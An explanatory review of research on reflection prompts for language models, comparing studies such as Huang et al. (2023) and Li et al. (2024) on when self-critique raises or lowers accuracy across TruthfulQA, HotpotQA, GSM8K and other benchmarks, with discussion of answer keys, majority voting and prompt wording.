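# When asking a language model to reflect on its answer helps and when it hurts

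## What a reflection prompt is and what it is tested on

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a large amount of existing text. A reflection prompt is an instruction for the model to review an answer it has given and then answer again. People type these prompts into chatbots, and developers build software that sends one after every answer. Researchers call the practice self-reflection, self-refinement, self-correction or self-improvement, and don't consistently distinguish between these terms.

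Asking a model to reflect on its answer rests on the hypothesis that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, as *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains. People proofreading a letter catch slips they missed while writing it, and perhaps a model can do the same. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) objects that a model able to correct its answer should have been able to give the correct one to begin with. The evidence does not settle the question. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024) found that reflection raised scores on questions about common misconceptions and lowered them on questions that require combining several facts.

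### The procedure

The usual procedure produces a first answer, a critique of it, and a revised answer. Huang and colleagues print a full example from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of 2023. The question asks how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days if he eats two a day and they are on sale at four for $5.00. The model first calculated, correctly, that half a pack a day costs $2.50, for a total of $75. The researchers then sent a fixed instruction: "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." In its critique, the model incorrectly reported a mistake. It calculated that a pack lasts two days and again put the daily cost at $2.50, but multiplied that by the 15 packs Terry needs instead of by the 30 days. After a last instruction to improve its answer based on the problems it had found, the model gave a revised answer of $37.50.

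The model's weights stay the same across the first answer, the critique and the revision. At each step, the model receives the whole exchange so far as text and continues it. If M stands for the model and x for the question, the first answer is y₀ = M(x), the critique is c = M(x, y₀), and the revised answer is y₁ = M(x, y₀, c). A bad critique can make the revised answer worse because y₁ depends on c. If the critique reports a mistake, the model generates its revised answer as a continuation of text that includes that report, even if the first answer was correct.

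The scheme varies between studies. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) use a separate critique only for harder open-ended reasoning. For logic problems and word games, the model just rereads the question and its answer. Li and colleagues collect several first answers to each question, obtain a critique of each, and then show the model all the answers and critiques and ask for one final answer. For one set of questions, their instruction also tells the model to leave out unnecessary apologies, presumably because chat models of the period tended to apologise when asked to look again.

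### Intrinsic reflection and outside feedback

The yogurt example shows intrinsic reflection, in which the model reviews its answer using only the question and its own words. In reflection with outside feedback, the model's first answer is also checked by another source. Kamoi and colleagues list the sources researchers have used, including code interpreters that run the model's program, search engines, human readers, stronger models, and answer keys. Answer-key feedback means telling the model, or the loop that runs it, whether the first answer was right. Many papers call this an oracle label.

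To repair an answer, a model must detect an error and then produce something better. Outside feedback does much of the detecting. When an interpreter returns an error message, the model still does the useful work of writing the repair, but the interpreter has found the fault. Stav and colleagues therefore argue that gains under outside feedback do not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. Answer-key feedback also prevents the model from spoiling a right answer, because the loop stops as soon as the answer is right. In the Terry example, it would have preserved the correct answer of $75.

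Only intrinsic reflection, in which the same model reviews its answer with no new information, tests whether a model can find its own mistakes. Most people who type "check that again" into a chatbot are asking for this kind of reflection, since someone who already had the right answer would have little reason to ask. Outside feedback can still be useful in practice. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that reflection improves answers when a reliable tool supplies the feedback.

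### The early methods

The first well-known methods used both kinds of reflection, and their results made it look like an easy way to improve answers. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticised its own replies to harmful requests against principles from a short written list, then rewrote them. The rewritten replies became training data for a less harmful model. The first rewrite almost always removed most of the harmful content, even though the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. With large models, an instruction to rewrite without any critique worked about as well. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, March 2023) turned critique and rewriting into a general method, repeated for up to four rounds, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, from writing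 dialogue to speeding up code. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, March 2023) had a model write notes on its failed attempts and try again with the notes in view. It reported a 20% gain on 100 questions that each require combining several facts, where the model's answers were checked against the answer key between attempts.

In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues found early evidence that reflection may do little for mathematics. On school word problems, the three models they tested gained 0.2 points or nothing. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, yet only about 75% of its first answers were right, so at least three quarters of its wrong answers must have passed review without an objection. Later critics also found flaws in how several of these early studies had measured their gains.

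### Four possible outcomes

A test of a reflection prompt compares a model's answers to the same question before and after reflection, and each can be right or wrong. The example of Terry's yogurts shows a harmful change, from right to wrong. Huang and colleagues also give an example of a helpful change, from wrong to right. A host has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will stay away. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the missing quarter twice and answered $18, then gave the correct $24 after reflection. But its critique called the figure of 0.75 bags per guest a mistake, although the question states that figure. A helpful change therefore doesn't prove that the model found its error.

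In the two remaining outcomes the verdict stays the same. A right answer survives the review, or a wrong one is still wrong afterwards, whether the model left it alone or swapped it for another wrong answer. Neither outcome moves the score. For a test of N questions, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) gives the net effect as

change in accuracy = (helpful changes − harmful changes) / N

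Reflection can change many answers and still have a small net effect. Stav and colleagues report all four outcomes for several models on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems. The models included Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Share of all questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right (helpful change) | 12.75% | 7.00% |
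| Right, then wrong (harmful change) | 13.25% | 3.25% |
| Right both times | 21.75% | 35.75% |
| Wrong both times | 52.25% | 54.00% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 35.00% | 39.00% |
| Accuracy of revised answers | 34.50% | 42.75% |

When asked to reflect, Claude Haiku corrected nearly twice as many wrong answers as DeepSeek, but its accuracy still fell by half a point because it also changed four times as many right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy alone doesn't show that reflection changed whether its answer was right on 26% of the questions.

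Two rates measure these tendencies independently of how many first answers a model gets right. The retention rate is the share of right first answers that are still right after reflection, and the recovery rate is the share of wrong first answers that reflection turns right. From the figures above, Claude Haiku's retention rate is 62% and its recovery rate is 20%. DeepSeek, the more cautious model, has rates of 92% and 11%, and it gained more on this test.

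### TruthfulQA and HotpotQA

The questions about misconceptions in the 2024 experiment came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark, or public test set. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, in 38 categories such as health, law and politics, so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a popular false belief. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, answered that you may develop arthritis, but the reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. The questions target what Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods, false statements that a model produces because people often write them. They tried candidate questions on GPT-3 and discarded the ones it consistently got right, which left 437, and then wrote another 380 without that filter. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared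 with 94% for a person with internet access, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones.

This benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. A revision that merely backs away from a claim can therefore count as a case where reflection helped. When Lin and colleagues replaced GPT-3's standard prompt with one that encouraged truthful answers, the share of truthful answers rose from about 20% to 58%. Most of that gain came from uninformative answers, since the share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

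The multi-hop questions, which require joining two or more facts, come from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). Yang and colleagues collected about 113,000 of them by showing paid online workers pairs of Wikipedia passages and asking for questions that need both. Li and colleagues give an example in their appendix: what nationality was James Henry Miller's wife? According to one passage, Miller was an English folk singer better known by his stage name, Ewan MacColl. According to another, Peggy Seeger is an American folksinger and was MacColl's wife until his death in 1989. The reader has to go from Miller to MacColl, from MacColl to Seeger, and from Seeger to "American". Yang and colleagues call a connecting link of this kind a bridge entity. A reader could easily answer wrongly, since the first passage describes Miller as English and the second mentions that Seeger has lived in Britain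 for more than 30 years.

Yang and colleagues classified a sample of 100 HotpotQA questions by hand and found that 42 were chains like this one. Others compare two things or look for something that meets several conditions. The researchers also sorted the collection by difficulty. The easy group is mostly single-passage questions. The medium group is multi-hop questions that a 2018 question-answering system answered correctly with high confidence, and the hard group is the rest.

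Researchers test models on HotpotQA in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse. In a closed-book test, the model sees only the question and must answer from what it memorised in training. In a test with supplied text, it also receives passages to read. One of the original versions of HotpotQA supplies ten passages, two that are needed to answer the question and eight distractors. TruthfulQA is normally closed-book. For HotpotQA, Li and colleagues supplied the text, while Huang and colleagues ran a closed-book test on 100 questions. In these tests, the first answers from closely related versions of GPT-3.5 exactly matched the reference answer 50.5% of the time with the text and 26% without it, though some of that gap may come from the different samples of questions.

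Reflection can be intrinsic in both settings, as long as the model sees the same text when it reflects as when it first answered. A model that has the passages and answered "English" can reread the one about Seeger and see that she is American. But in a closed-book test, a model that never memorised whom MacColl married has nothing to reread and can only guess again.

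## The experiment that found opposite effects on two benchmarks

In 2023, Huang and colleagues argued that many early gains attributed to reflection had other causes. They said researchers had used the answer key to decide when to stop the loop, or had tuned the reflection prompt more carefully than the initial prompt. Li and colleagues followed up on this argument in June 2024 with a paper that aimed to test intrinsic reflection more strictly. They used TruthfulQA and HotpotQA because earlier studies of reflection had used both.

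### Four answers, four critiques and a final answer

In their protocol the model first answers the question four times. Each answer comes from a fresh copy of the same prompt, so none can influence another, and they differ only because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The model then receives the question with one of its answers and writes a critique, and does the same separately for the other three. In the last step it receives all four answers and all four critiques in one long prompt and gives a final answer. With M and x as before, aⱼ for the j-th answer and cⱼ for its critique, the steps are:

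aⱼ = M(x), for j = 1, 2, 3, 4

cⱼ = M(x, aⱼ)

y₁ = M(x, a₁, c₁, a₂, c₂, a₃, c₃, a₄, c₄)

The model writes nine pieces of text per question, compared with one in standard prompting. For their main tests, Li and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 that accepts long inputs, because the answers and critiques together could exceed the ordinary version's limit. They used a single version so that OpenAI's updates could not affect the results.

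For example, the four answers to the question about the nationality of James Henry Miller's wife might be "American" three times and "English" once. The final answer would then depend on the critiques. A good critique of "English" would point out that the passage about Peggy Seeger calls her American, but a bad critique of "American" might object that she has lived in Britain for more than 30 years.

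Many studies of reflection repeat the usual procedure over several rounds, but Li and colleagues decided against this. Following Huang and colleagues, they argued that asking again implies the earlier answer was wrong, since people seldom repeat a question when they are happy with the reply. A model might then change its answer because of that hint, regardless of its critique.

The protocol keeps the hint out of the four initial answers but reintroduces it in the last step. The prompt templates in the appendix format that step as a conversation in which a user asks the question, gets an answer, requests a critique, and then asks the same question again as if for the first time. By the time the model gives its final answer, the user in this conversation has asked the question several times, although no real user repeated it.

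The candidates-only control deals with part of this problem. Li and colleagues call it "exploration-only". The model again receives its four earlier answers and the repeated question, but no critiques:

y₁ = M(x, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄)

Without this control, a gain from the full procedure would be hard to interpret. A model that sees four of its own answers can pick the most common one, which may raise its score without any reflection. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 mostly did something like this when it had no critiques to read. The difference between the control and standard prompting measures the effect of seeing earlier answers and being asked the question again. The difference between full reflection and the control measures the effect of the critiques, because both prompts repeat the question equally often.

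### Results for GPT-3.5

Li and colleagues scored TruthfulQA with two automatic measures of similarity. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and BLEURT is a trained model that estimates how close two texts are in meaning. Each measure compares the model's answer with a preferred reference answer and an undesired one. For HotpotQA, they counted exact matches with the reference answer. They also checked 1,000 randomly chosen questions by hand, because exact matching often gave no credit to correct answers that were worded differently.

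| GPT-3.5 | Standard prompting | Candidates only | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, ROUGE-1 | 57.5 ± 1.1 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| TruthfulQA, BLEURT | 66.8 ± 1.9 | 60.7 | 72.8 |
| HotpotQA, accuracy by hand | 80.3 ± 0.5 | 80.8 | 76.2 |
| HotpotQA, exact match | 50.5 ± 0.4 | 47.3 | 37.0 |

The paper became known for finding that reflection outperformed standard prompting on both measures for TruthfulQA but did worse on both measures for HotpotQA.

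On HotpotQA, the control clearly traces the harm to the critiques. Showing GPT-3.5 its four earlier answers changed accuracy by only half a point, but adding the critiques lowered it by 4.6 points. Reflection produced a net loss of about 41 right answers out of 1,000 compared with standard prompting. Li and colleagues do not report how many answers reflection corrected and how many it spoiled across the whole test, so it may have spoiled far more than 41.

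The TruthfulQA results are harder to interpret. Critiques raised the BLEURT score 12.1 points above the control, but half of that gain only made up for a 6.1-point drop that appeared when the model saw its earlier answers without critiques. ROUGE-1 shows no such drop. On that measure, the control scored about the same as standard prompting, and critiques added 3.6 points. It is unclear why seeing four earlier answers would lower one measure of similarity so much and not the other, and Li and colleagues do not discuss it. The safer figure for TruthfulQA is the total gain over standard prompting, which was 3.3 points by ROUGE-1 and 6.0 by BLEURT.

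The table gives a ± figure only for standard prompting, so it does not show how much the other two conditions would vary if someone ran them again. For the hand-checked scores, a rough calculation is possible: two unrelated samples of 1,000 questions, with true accuracies near 80%, would rarely differ by more than about 3.6 points by chance. The fall of 4.1 points is just outside that range. The conditions were presumably compared on the same questions, which narrows the range somewhat, so the fall is probably real, though its size is uncertain by a few points.

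### Llama 2 and Mixtral

In the appendices, Li and colleagues repeat the test on two models that anyone can download: the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B.

| | Standard prompting | Candidates only | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, TruthfulQA ROUGE-1 | 53.8 ± 0.4 | 51.7 | 53.8 |
| Llama 2, TruthfulQA BLEURT | 60.9 ± 0.6 | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| Llama 2, HotpotQA accuracy | 61.0 ± 1.0 | 62.9 | 57.5 |
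| Mixtral, TruthfulQA ROUGE-1 | 59.1 ± 1.0 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| Mixtral, TruthfulQA BLEURT | 71.5 ± 0.4 | 73.9 | 71.7 |
| Mixtral, HotpotQA accuracy | 89.8 ± 0.3 | 90.9 | 89.2 |

They describe both models as following the pattern of GPT-3.5. Llama 2 does follow it, but more weakly. Its HotpotQA accuracy fell by 3.5 points and its BLEURT score on TruthfulQA rose by 2.1, although its ROUGE-1 score was the same at the end as at the start.

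Mixtral's results fit this pattern much less well. Its HotpotQA accuracy fell by 0.6 points, or six questions in a thousand, which could easily be chance. On TruthfulQA, the critiques raised ROUGE-1 by 2.0 points compared with the control but lowered BLEURT by 2.2. By BLEURT, Mixtral did best when it looked at its four answers without the critiques.

When Li and colleagues broke down Mixtral's HotpotQA results by question difficulty and the share of first answers that were right, they found that, unlike the other models, it did not benefit from reflection in any group. They suggest that Mixtral responds little to instructions to reflect, so the critiques in the prompt mostly distract it. In support of this, adding critiques made GPT-3.5's final answer follow the majority of the candidates noticeably less often but made almost no difference with Mixtral. This may well explain Mixtral's results,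 but it also means that the evidence for a split comes mainly from GPT-3.5, with some support from Llama 2.

### What happened in repeated rounds

Another appendix reports a version with repeated rounds, which the main protocol excludes. GPT-3.5 answers the question, criticises its answer, and then answers again given the first answer and critique, so that a₂ = M(x, a₁, c₁). This repeats until the final answer. In the candidates-only version, the model is presumably given the same question again with only its earlier answers above it.

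| GPT-3.5 | Standard prompting | Candidates only | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA accuracy, independent answers | 80.3 | 80.8 | 76.2 |
| HotpotQA accuracy, repeated rounds | 80.2 | 69.7 | 71.9 |
| TruthfulQA BLEURT, independent answers | 66.8 | 60.7 | 72.8 |
| TruthfulQA BLEURT, repeated rounds | 66.8 | 70.1 | 72.9 |

Li and colleagues write that there is "no significant difference" between the two procedures. That is fair for the direction of the overall effect, since reflection raised the TruthfulQA score and lowered HotpotQA accuracy with both. But it describes the HotpotQA numbers poorly. Without critiques, accuracy was 11.1 points lower in repeated rounds than with independent answers, and with critiques it was 4.3 points lower.

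The role of the critiques changes even more. With independent answers, the critiques caused the entire drop in the HotpotQA score. In repeated rounds, asking again without critiques lowered the score by 10.5 points, and adding critiques recovered 2.2 of them. On TruthfulQA, the critiques' contribution to BLEURT shrank from 12.1 points to 2.8, because the control scored above standard prompting in repeated rounds but below it with independent answers. So the same model, questions and critique prompts support opposite conclusions about whether critiques help with multi-hop questions, depending on how the researchers collected the earlier answers.

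The content of the earlier answers is a likely reason why asking again does so much harm in one procedure and none in the other, even though the final prompts look alike. GPT-3.5 was right about 80% of the time on HotpotQA, so four independent answers usually agree on the right one, and a model that follows the majority will keep it. In repeated rounds, the model gives each new answer after being asked the question again. If it abandons a right answer in the second round, it starts the third with conflicting answers and no majority for the right one. Li and colleagues do not test this explanation, but printing the intermediate answers would be enough to check it.

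These figures strengthen the case for excluding repeated rounds. The appendix by Li and colleagues contains better evidence for that choice than the argument they give, which they took from Huang and colleagues. The version with repeated rounds is also closer to what happens when a chatbot user asks the same question several times. In that version, GPT-3.5 lost about ten points even though no one had mentioned a mistake.

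### How much weight the split can bear

The two halves of the experiment differ in several ways besides the type of question, and any of these differences could have contributed to the result. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that reflection helps with misconceptions and hurts with chains of facts.

One difference is that people judged the HotpotQA answers, but nobody judged whether the TruthfulQA answers were true. Those were scored by similarity, and a higher score means that the answers moved closer in wording or meaning to a preferred reference, relative to an undesired one. Such answers are often true, but a true answer can score badly and a false one can score well. For example, when asked about cracking your knuckles, a model might answer that there is no good evidence of a link with arthritis. This is reasonable, but it shares the word "arthritis" with the false reference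 and hardly any words with the true one, which is that nothing in particular happens. A critique could also shift the score by making the next answer more cautious in tone, without correcting any false belief. The gain on TruthfulQA is therefore weaker evidence than the loss on HotpotQA.

On HotpotQA, accuracy after reflection fell by 4.1 points when graded by hand and by 13.5 points when measured by exact match. If the two scores describe comparable sets of questions, about 30% of the answers under standard prompting were correct but did not match the reference answer word for word, and after reflection about 39% were. Roughly 9 of the 13.5 points would then reflect a change in the form of the answers, such as "She was American" in place of "American". The final prompt did ask for a short answer without explanation, but the model's context already contained several critiques, which may have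 led it to write fuller sentences. A study that used only exact match would have reported a drop about three times as large as the hand-graded one. The hand grading also has limits, since Li and colleagues do not report whether the graders knew which condition an answer came from, or how often two graders agreed.

Another difference between the tasks is that GPT-3.5 was given source text only for HotpotQA. The drop there therefore shows that reflection made the model worse at answering from text it was given. Reflection may affect multi-hop answers differently when the model has to recall the facts, as it usually does when someone asks a chatbot such a question without attaching a document.

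The wording of the critique prompts also differs. The TruthfulQA prompt is "Please critique your responses". The HotpotQA prompt is an instruction to review and critique the previous response without unnecessary apologies, with a reminder that the model can go back to the text. Neither prompt mentions that the answer may already be right. The revision prompt that Stav and colleagues use for open-ended questions includes an instruction to keep the original logic if the critique found no errors. A similar instruction might have kept GPT-3.5 from abandoning some of its right answers on HotpotQA.

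Wording can change the size of the effect. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* compares five reflection prompts on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, using 11 models and holding the first answers fixed. All five prompts lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least, and prompts that pushed the models harder to switch answers added more harmful changes than helpful ones. Since every wording lowered the average, the difference between two critique prompts is unlikely to fully explain the opposite effects in the experiment on TruthfulQA and HotpotQA. But it could explain a few points, and the effects in that experiment are only that large.

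The printed templates also contain smaller mismatches. The final TruthfulQA prompt includes three answers with their critiques, although the protocol calls for four and the HotpotQA prompt includes all four. The TruthfulQA prompt may have been shortened for the appendix. The standard TruthfulQA prompt is only the question, while the prompts for the other two conditions begin by telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. The HotpotQA answering prompts all share the same opening and worked example.

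The benchmarks also differ in how often the model's first answers were right, and Li and colleagues give this more weight than the type of question. They suggest that reflection helped on TruthfulQA because fewer first answers there were good. With only two benchmarks, the experiment cannot separate that explanation from the others. It does show that the same model, under the same protocol, can gain from reflection on one set of questions and lose on another, so an average over many tasks can hide effects in both directions.

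### Tests on later models

All three models date from 2023, and developers have long since replaced them, so the exact scores are now of historical interest. None of them is a reasoning model, which would write a long chain of reasoning, often re-checking its work, before answering.

Yang (2026), who co-wrote the study, reprints the experiment as a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, with the same three models and the same numbers. The thesis adds the interpretation that models often fail to understand their own output, and that reflection without outside feedback can reinforce the false statements in a first answer. The experiment gives this little support. If reflection only reinforced false first answers, wrong answers would stay wrong and scores would not change. But scores fell on HotpotQA, which means some right answers became wrong, and rose on TruthfulQA, where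 false first answers are the whole difficulty.

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) provides newer evidence on TruthfulQA. Llama 3 8B, a stronger successor to Llama 2, answered all 817 questions, then criticised and revised its answers. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was both truthful and informative, so an empty "I have no comment" did not count as good. Reflection helped a little, raising the share of good answers by 3.1 percentage points from a baseline of 61.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 5.6 points.

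Sun then gave the same stored answers to other judges. Revision still produced a gain of 2.7 points when the judge was a large Qwen model from Alibaba, but a loss of 3.9 points when it was GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model. The loss was again too large to be explained by chance. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter, accepting only 39.4% of the first answers. The judges disagreed mostly about truthfulness, and mainly on revisions that were longer than the first answer. The length limit for revisions was twice that for first answers, and a longer answer makes more claims, any of which a strict judge may find false.

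If two competent judges can score the same answers and disagree about whether reflection helped or hurt, then the older result, a gain in similarity to reference answers, is weak evidence that reflection makes models more truthful. In an earlier test with a different prompt, Sun also found a gain of 12 points on the first 100 questions, four times the gain on the full set, which shows how misleading a small test of one prompt can be.

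For HotpotQA, the closest newer test is a benchmark of correction methods by Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*. They ran nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on about 100 questions from each of several collections. On HotpotQA the models averaged 80.76% without reflection, almost the same starting point as GPT-3.5 in the older study. The change then depended on the method:

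| Method, without outside tools | Change in HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| RCI (find problems in the answer, then improve it) | −1.09 |
| Chain-of-Verification (write checking questions, answer them, revise) | +2.28 |
| Self-Refine | +4.73 |
| Reflexion | −11.24 |

RCI, the closest of these methods to a plain reflection prompt, produced a small loss, which is consistent with the older result but too small to confirm it. An instruction to reason step by step, with no reflection, gained 2.53 points, and Chain-of-Verification gained slightly less. Reflexion did badly here because it lacked the outside information it was designed to use. Tie and colleagues suggest that without tools, the weaker models got stuck and kept producing wrong answers. With tools restored, Reflexion gained 7.22 points.

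Neither Sun nor Tie and colleagues repeat the protocol with four independent answers and a candidates-only control, so the effect of the critiques alone remains untested on these newer models. With about 100 questions, changes of a point or two mean little. But on the same questions, methods that all ask a model to review its own work ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of nearly 5, too wide a range to explain by the questions being multi-hop.

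## What a fair test must control: answer keys, extra samples and prompt wording

A reported gain may come from some detail of the test rather than from reflection. In 2023, Huang and colleagues re-examined several well-known gains. The gains disappeared when they removed the answer key, accounted for the extra responses, or put the full instructions in the first prompt.

### Answer keys

Huang and colleagues chose three benchmarks on which earlier researchers had reported large gains with answer-key feedback: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (everyday questions with five options each) and closed-book HotpotQA (the same 100 questions that Shinn and colleagues had used for Reflexion). GPT-3.5 answered every question. GPT-4 answered 200 questions from each of the first two benchmarks and all 100 from HotpotQA. Both models took each test with answer-key feedback and again with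 intrinsic reflection.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | With answer key | Intrinsic, one round | Intrinsic, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

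On CommonSenseQA, reflection lowered GPT-3.5's score by 38 points without the answer key and raised it by 14 with the key. When the key is used so that the model revises only wrong answers, the score can't fall, and it will usually rise even if the model guesses. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the questions wrong. If it had picked at random among the four remaining options, and then among the last three if it was still wrong, it would have reached 87.9%, only 1.8 points below its actual score of 89.7%. GPT-4 would have reached 91% by guessing but scored only 85.5%, presumably because it often kept a wrong answer when asked to review it.

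Guessing can't explain the gain on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. GPT-3.5 corrected about a third of its wrong answers once Huang and colleagues used the answer key to identify them. Some of these corrections may have been luck, since both models ran at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next piece of text, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Either way, GPT-3.5 could often produce a right answer on a second try, but without the key it couldn't identify which answers needed one.

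The evidence of harm is uneven. On HotpotQA, a fall from 26% to 25% is one question, and GPT-4's fall from 49% to 43% is six. Huang and colleagues left HotpotQA out of their analysis of changed answers because the sample was small. They also tested GPT-4-Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 200 questions from each of the other two benchmarks. After two rounds, Llama 2 had lost more than 25 points on both, while GPT-4-Turbo had lost three questions on one and two on the other. The study therefore shows severe damage in the weaker models, but mainly a lack of improvement in the stronger ones.

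### Extra samples

A single round of reflection takes three calls to the model, so a fair test should compare it with another method that uses the same number of calls, rather than with one ordinary answer. The obvious choice is self-consistency, which samples several independent answers and takes the most common one.

Voting works when a model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong answer. Suppose 60% of a model's independently sampled answers to a yes-or-no question are right. The majority of three samples will then be right 65% of the time, and the majority of nine 73% of the time, even if no sample contains any insight into the others' mistakes.

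Huang and colleagues used self-consistency to re-examine multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues proposed in 2023. In this method, three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a problem separately, then twice read each other's answers and respond again, for a total of nine responses. Du and colleagues had tested it on 100 GSM8K problems, and Huang and colleagues used the same prompts on all 1,319. A single response scored 76.7%.

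| Responses per problem | Self-consistency | Multi-agent debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate beats a single answer by more than six points, but a vote among three answers does nearly as well with half as many responses or fewer. With nine responses each, voting beats debate by 5.2 points, or about 69 problems. The second round of debate used three more responses and did not improve accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is better described as a way of reaching consistency than as a form of critique.

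Ordinary reflection does poorly in the same comparison. GPT-3.5's revised answers scored 75.1% on GSM8K after three calls, while a vote among three answers from an earlier version of the model scored 82.5%. Voting requires answers that can match, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice options but not essays.

### A weak first prompt

Reflection can also appear to help when the review prompt contains instructions that the first prompt should have included. Huang and colleagues found this in CommonGen-Hard, one of the seven tasks Madaan and colleagues had used to test Self-Refine. The model must write coherent text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and its score is the share of those concepts that appear.

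The original first prompt did not clearly say that the text must include every concept, but the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues ran the original prompts on GPT-3.5, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1 after seven calls. They then added one sentence to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph that includes all of the concepts. The first answer alone scored 81.8, and applying the original reflection procedure to it lowered the score to 75.1.

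Adding one sentence to the first prompt therefore raised the score by 28.8 points, compared with 8.1 for six additional calls. The model could already do the task, and reflection was a slow way of telling it what the task was. Reflection could still help someone with a vague prompt, but the gain came from clearer instructions, and anyone who can write those into the feedback prompt can write them into the first one.

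### The wording of the reflection prompt

Huang and colleagues also tested three feedback prompts to see whether better wording would make intrinsic reflection work. None raised accuracy above that of the first answers, but how far it fell depended on both the prompt and the task. On GSM8K, Llama 2 started at 62.0%. After one round of reflection, it scored 43.5% when told that its answer could be either correct or incorrect, and 58.0% when simply asked to verify the answer and explain. On CommonSenseQA the order reversed, with 37.5% for the first wording and 24.0% for the second.

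*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of prompt wording more clearly. Llama-3-8B reconsidered its answers under three prompts. One repeated the question, one encouraged the model to be confident in correct answers, and one told it to look for errors. The benchmarks were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). The paper reports retention and recovery rates, so we can calculate accuracy after the confidence and error-finding prompts if we assume the first answers were the same throughout.

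| Llama-3-8B (%) | Average retention | Average recovery | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy | BoolQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | | | 71.0 | 62.2 | 62.3 |
| Question asked again | 90.9 | 29.3 | 78.1 | 64.0 | 64.8 |
| Confidence prompt | 96.2 | 14.6 | 75.9 | 62.3 | 63.2 |
| Fault-finding prompt | 67.8 | 48.7 | 69.1 | 57.8 | 57.5 |

Compared with asking the question again, the fault-finding prompt cut average retention by 23.1 points and raised recovery by 19.4. The confidence prompt raised retention by 5.3 points and cut recovery by 14.7. On all three benchmarks, reflection hurt this model with the fault-finding prompt but helped when the question was simply asked again. Yang and colleagues suggest that such differences in prompt wording may explain part of the dispute in the literature.

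On BoolQ, the fault-finding prompt made the model switch answers much more often, but hardly any better at picking which answers to switch. BoolQ questions are yes-or-no, so any switch from a wrong answer lands on the right one, and the share of wrong answers corrected is also the share switched. When asked the question again, the model switched 14% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Under the fault-finding prompt, it switched 45% and 62%, a rise of about 32 points in both rates.

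### The case for neutral wording and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blame the negative results on biased prompts and random sampling. An instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some, so a model that follows instructions will report them. A temperature above zero changes some answers at random, which lowers accuracy overall when most first answers are right. Liu and colleagues kept the first prompt from Huang and colleagues but replaced the later ones. Their neutral prompt asks the model to verify whether the response "provides the most appropriate answer to the question", and then to answer the original question based on the responses above.

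With this wording and a temperature of 0, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose for all four models they tested, by between 0.6 and 1.1 points. With the fault-finding prompts, it fell by between 5.8 and 11.7 points for three of the four. The counts for GPT-3.5 on the 1,221 questions of CommonSenseQA show where the difference came from:

| GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA | Fault-finding prompt | Neutral prompt |
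|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 149 | 11 |
| Helpful changes | 32 | 12 |
| Wrong answers swapped for other wrong answers | 43 | 17 |
| Accuracy (75.92% before reflection) | 66.34% | 76.00% |

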